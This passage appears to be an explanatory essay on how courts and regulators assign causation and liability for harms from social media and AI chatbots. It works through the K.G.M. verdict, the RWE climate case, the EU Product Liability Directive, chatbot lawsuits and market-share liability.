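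The trial was a bellwether, a test case meant to help both sides estimate what thousands of similar claims might be worth. Both sides have learned little from later ones. In July a second claimant dropped her case against Meta after settling with the other companies, and all four companies settled with two more claimants before or around the start of a trial in November. *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (Bansal, 2026) quotes the law professor Gregory Dickinson, who thinks the companies have decent defences on causation but don't want to risk putting them to a jury. A company may also settle to keep its documents out of court. The settlements therefore show that the companies considered trials risky, but that is only weak evidence that their platforms harmed these particular claimants.

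### What the split did not measure

On the *Verdict Form* for damages, jurors assigned a "percentage of responsibility" only to Meta and YouTube, and the two percentages had to add up to 100. The 70 to 30 split therefore doesn't show that Instagram caused 70% of K.G.M.'s depression. If the form had also listed TikTok and Snap, and the jurors had given those two 40% between them, the same ratio would have left Meta with 42% and YouTube with 18%. In California, including other companies can reduce what a defendant pays, because each defendant is liable only for its own share of damages for distress. But a defendant who wants jurors to assign a share to an absent company has to prove that company's fault.

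The form did not assign a percentage to her home life either. In principle, jurors should account for her home life in the amount of compensation, which should cover only the harm the defendants caused or made worse. But these jurors gave a single figure, so nobody can tell how much they allowed for other causes.

Responsibility can also include blame. Jurors who thought the two platforms had contributed equally to the plaintiff's illness could still have chosen 70 to 30 because Meta's internal documents were more damaging. The split therefore does not correspond to any formal measure of causal share, such as the Shapley value, and it does not show how much better off she would have been if YouTube alone had been careful.

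### One emitter's share of climate harm

In a German climate case, the plaintiff based the defendant's share of the cost on its emissions instead of a jury's judgement. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide, lives in Huaraz, Peru, below a lake that melting glaciers have enlarged. In 2015 he sued the energy company RWE. One study had attributed 0.47% of the world's industrial greenhouse gas emissions to RWE, so he asked it to pay 0.47% of the cost of protecting his home from a flood, or about €17,000.

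The Higher Regional Court in Hamm dismissed Saúl Luciano Lliuya's climate claim against the energy company RWE in May 2025. The court's experts put the chance of a flood reaching his house within 30 years at about 1%, which the judges considered too low to count as an imminent threat. But the judges held that German law could in principle make a large emitter pay in proportion to its emissions, even when there are many other emitters. Because the claim failed on other grounds, this part of the judgment does not bind other courts.

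Under a but-for test, RWE would almost certainly not have counted as a cause, because the lake would have been nearly as dangerous without its 0.47% of emissions. A proportional share avoids this problem, and it suits greenhouse gases because a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whoever emits it. AI has no comparable unit, since two companies' systems may answer the same number of questions while one produces far more fraud or dangerous advice.

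The two cases also show that causation has several parts. Lliuya had a good measure of RWE's contribution but could not show that the danger to his own house was great enough. K.G.M. persuaded a jury that the platforms had harmed her, but there was no physical measure for dividing the responsibility.

### How much proof, and who holds the documents

In most American civil cases, the claimant must show that her account is more likely true than not, which Plaintiff Magazine expresses as 51% confidence. Punitive damages in California require clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, a higher standard but still lower than the criminal one of proof beyond reasonable doubt.

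The more-likely-than-not rule can let a company escape liability for harm it certainly caused. Suppose 100 of a chatbot's heavy users would have developed a mental disorder anyway, and the chatbot raises the number to 150. It has caused 50 disorders, but the chance that it caused any particular user's disorder is only one in three. If nothing else distinguishes the users, all 150 would lose their claims. If the number had risen to 250, the chance would be 60% and all 250 could win, including the 100 who would have been ill anyway. California relaxes the rule for cancers linked to asbestos, but no similar exception exists for AI. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 435. Causation for Asbestos-Related Cancer Claims* (2025), a claimant may rely on expert evidence that the exposure was a substantial factor contributing to the risk of cancer.

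A claimant may do better than these averages if she can see the company's records, such as its test results and the logs of her own conversations. American courts let her demand relevant documents before trial, a procedure called discovery. K.G.M.'s lawyers relied heavily on documents they obtained this way. But little discovery usually takes place until a complaint has survived a motion to dismiss, so someone who needs the documents to make a plausible complaint may never get them. Many European countries give claimants much less access to such documents.

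The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A claimant need not prove negligence, but she must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, but only what is necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets.

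The directive adds presumptions that the company can rebut. Courts must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose the evidence, if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. They must presume causation if the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult after disclosure, a claimant who shows that a defect or a causal link is likely can receive a presumption on that point.

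Under the directive, companies liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, so a firm that sells a tutoring app and the developer of a defective model inside it could each have to compensate an injured student in full. The directive covers medically recognised psychological harm, but discrimination or purely financial loss alone does not support a claim. It also has no market-share rule, so it helps people who know which product injured them much more than people who know only that some AI system did.

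### Lawsuits over chatbots

Some suits against AI developers involve several companies, though each usually concerns one chatbot. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after the death of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots. She also sued Google, which had a licensing deal with the company and, she alleged, had supplied technology and support. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed claims against both to proceed. Google denied responsibility, and in January 2026 the companies agreed to settle this and several similar cases. The ruling at least shows that a company that did not run the chatbot may have to answer allegations that it supplied a component or knowingly assisted.

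The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that the company brought forward the launch of GPT-4o to get ahead of Google and squeezed months of safety testing into a week. OpenAI denied causing his death. It argued that he had been at risk for years and had broken its terms of use, and that ChatGPT had suggested more than 100 times that he seek help. Like Meta's argument about K.G.M.'s home life, this raises the question of whether the product made an existing danger worse.

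Even if everything the parents allege is true, Google would not be liable for making OpenAI hurry, because ordinary competition breaches no duty to a rival's customers. Rivalry can explain why a company was careless, and may help show that it knew it was taking a risk. A partner is more exposed to liability than a rival. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued Microsoft as well as OpenAI, alleging that Microsoft approved GPT-4o's release knowing that testing had been cut short. The allegation concerns Microsoft's own decision, rather than pressure it exerted as a competitor or investor.

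### Which AI harms fit the rules

The existing rules work best when a court can identify a victim, a product and a point at which a company should have acted differently. The table lists harms that fit these rules to varying degrees.

| Harm | Closest legal tool | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot worsens a user's illness | Substantial-factor test | Separating its effect from other causes |
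| A criminal uses one of several models to defraud someone, and nobody can tell which | Alternative or market-share liability | The models differ in how easily criminals can misuse them |
| Fake videos from many models together overwhelm fact-checkers | A proportional share, as in the RWE case | No agreed measure of each company's contribution |
| Every developer shortens its safety tests | Negligence claims against each | Proving that a longer test would have prevented a particular injury |
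| People lose trust in the news | A government lawsuit or regulation | No individual victim with a measurable loss |

Market-share liability could badly misallocate damages if courts applied it to AI models, because they are much less alike than DES pills. Suppose company A has 80% of the market and its model refuses 99% of requests to help with fraud. Company B has 20%, and its model refuses half. If customers of both make such requests equally often, then out of every 1,000 requests, A's model fulfills 8 and B's fulfills 100. B would account for about 93% of the fraud but pay only 20% of the damages. A court could instead divide damages by each company's share of the harmful outputs, but it would need reliable records from both.

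A firm can be negligent even if it takes as much care as the rest of its industry. In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for failing to provide working radios, although most tugs had none. Judge Learned Hand wrote that an entire trade may lag in adopting precautions. So an AI developer cannot defend short safety tests merely by showing that its rivals' tests are just as short. A claimant would still have to show that a longer test would probably have found the flaw that injured her.

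In *Sindell*, the California Supreme Court rejected a theory that would make every company liable for following a poor industry standard. A federal trial court had used a version of this theory in *Hall v. Du Pont* (1972), after blasting caps without warnings injured 13 children. Only six American manufacturers made blasting caps, and they had delegated some safety work to their trade association. The *Sindell* court thought it unfair to apply the theory to about 200 drug makers, because they had no such arrangement and the government largely set their standards.

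Leading AI developers look more like the makers of blasting caps because they are few, their safety standards are mostly voluntary, and many belong to the Frontier Model Forum. But under the Forum's agreement to share information about threats, each member still decides how long to test. The resemblance would be much closer if the members jointly set a minimum test and that minimum proved careless.

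A critic might also compare the AI race to a street race. Courts have held both drivers liable when only one of them hit somebody, because each had encouraged the other's dangerous driving. AI executives know about their race and often warn that their rivals are careless, but knowledge is not enough. A plaintiff would have to show a common plan, or that one company gave another substantial help or encouragement to act carelessly. The court in *Sindell* held that "parallel or imitative conduct" did not meet this test. If the companies' conduct merely converged, each would therefore be liable only for its own carelessness.

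Governments can sometimes sue over harm that no single victim could prove. The day before the K.G.M. verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking the state's consumer protection law. The state did not have to show that Instagram had caused a particular child's illness. In August, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle claims by 52 attorneys general, according to Bansal. Governments could bring similar suits against AI companies over misleading statements about safety, but only if the companies had broken a law.

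### Whether regulators should need as much proof

Regulators do not have to show who injured whom. In the example of the chatbot that raises the number of disorders from 100 to 150, no user can prove that it caused her illness, but a regulator has good evidence of 50 extra cases and could require a safer design. This is a strong reason to allow regulation without proof of individual causation. It does not settle whether regulators should also be able to act on weaker evidence that the product causes any harm at all.

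One argument for letting regulators act on weaker evidence than courts require is that their mistakes can have different consequences. The courts' more-likely-than-not rule makes sense if wrongly taking $1 million from a company is about as bad as wrongly denying a victim $1 million. A safety rule may have very different stakes. Suppose longer tests would cost the industry $100 million a year and would prevent $500 million of harm if short tests really are dangerous. The rule's expected benefit exceeds its cost if the probability that short tests are dangerous is above 20%. Regulation can also prevent deaths, whereas compensation comes after them, and requiring a precaution does not accuse a company of having hurt anyone.

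The opposing argument is that a mistaken rule can do more damage than a mistaken verdict. A rule binds both careful and careless companies, may keep useful products from people who need them, and often outlasts the evidence behind it. Large companies can absorb the costs more easily than newcomers, which is one reason critics suspect large companies of asking for rules. The calculation above also depends on estimates of costs and benefits that regulators may get wrong. If the tests cost $450 million, the necessary probability rises to 90%, well above what a civil court requires.

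American law takes a middle position on some of these points. In 1980, the Supreme Court struck down a stricter limit on workers' exposure to benzene, which causes leukaemia, because the safety agency had not shown a significant risk at the existing level. But the leading opinion allowed the agency to rely on reputable scientific opinion even if it was uncertain, and to err on the side of overprotecting workers.

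The proof needed to justify an AI rule should depend on what the rule requires. A ban on releasing a model needs much better evidence than a duty to report how long a company tested it and which flaws users later found. Such reports would cost little, and after a year or two they would show whether models tested for days had more serious flaws than models tested for months. A regulator could use that comparison to decide whether to require longer tests, and an injured person could use it to argue that a longer test would have found the flaw.
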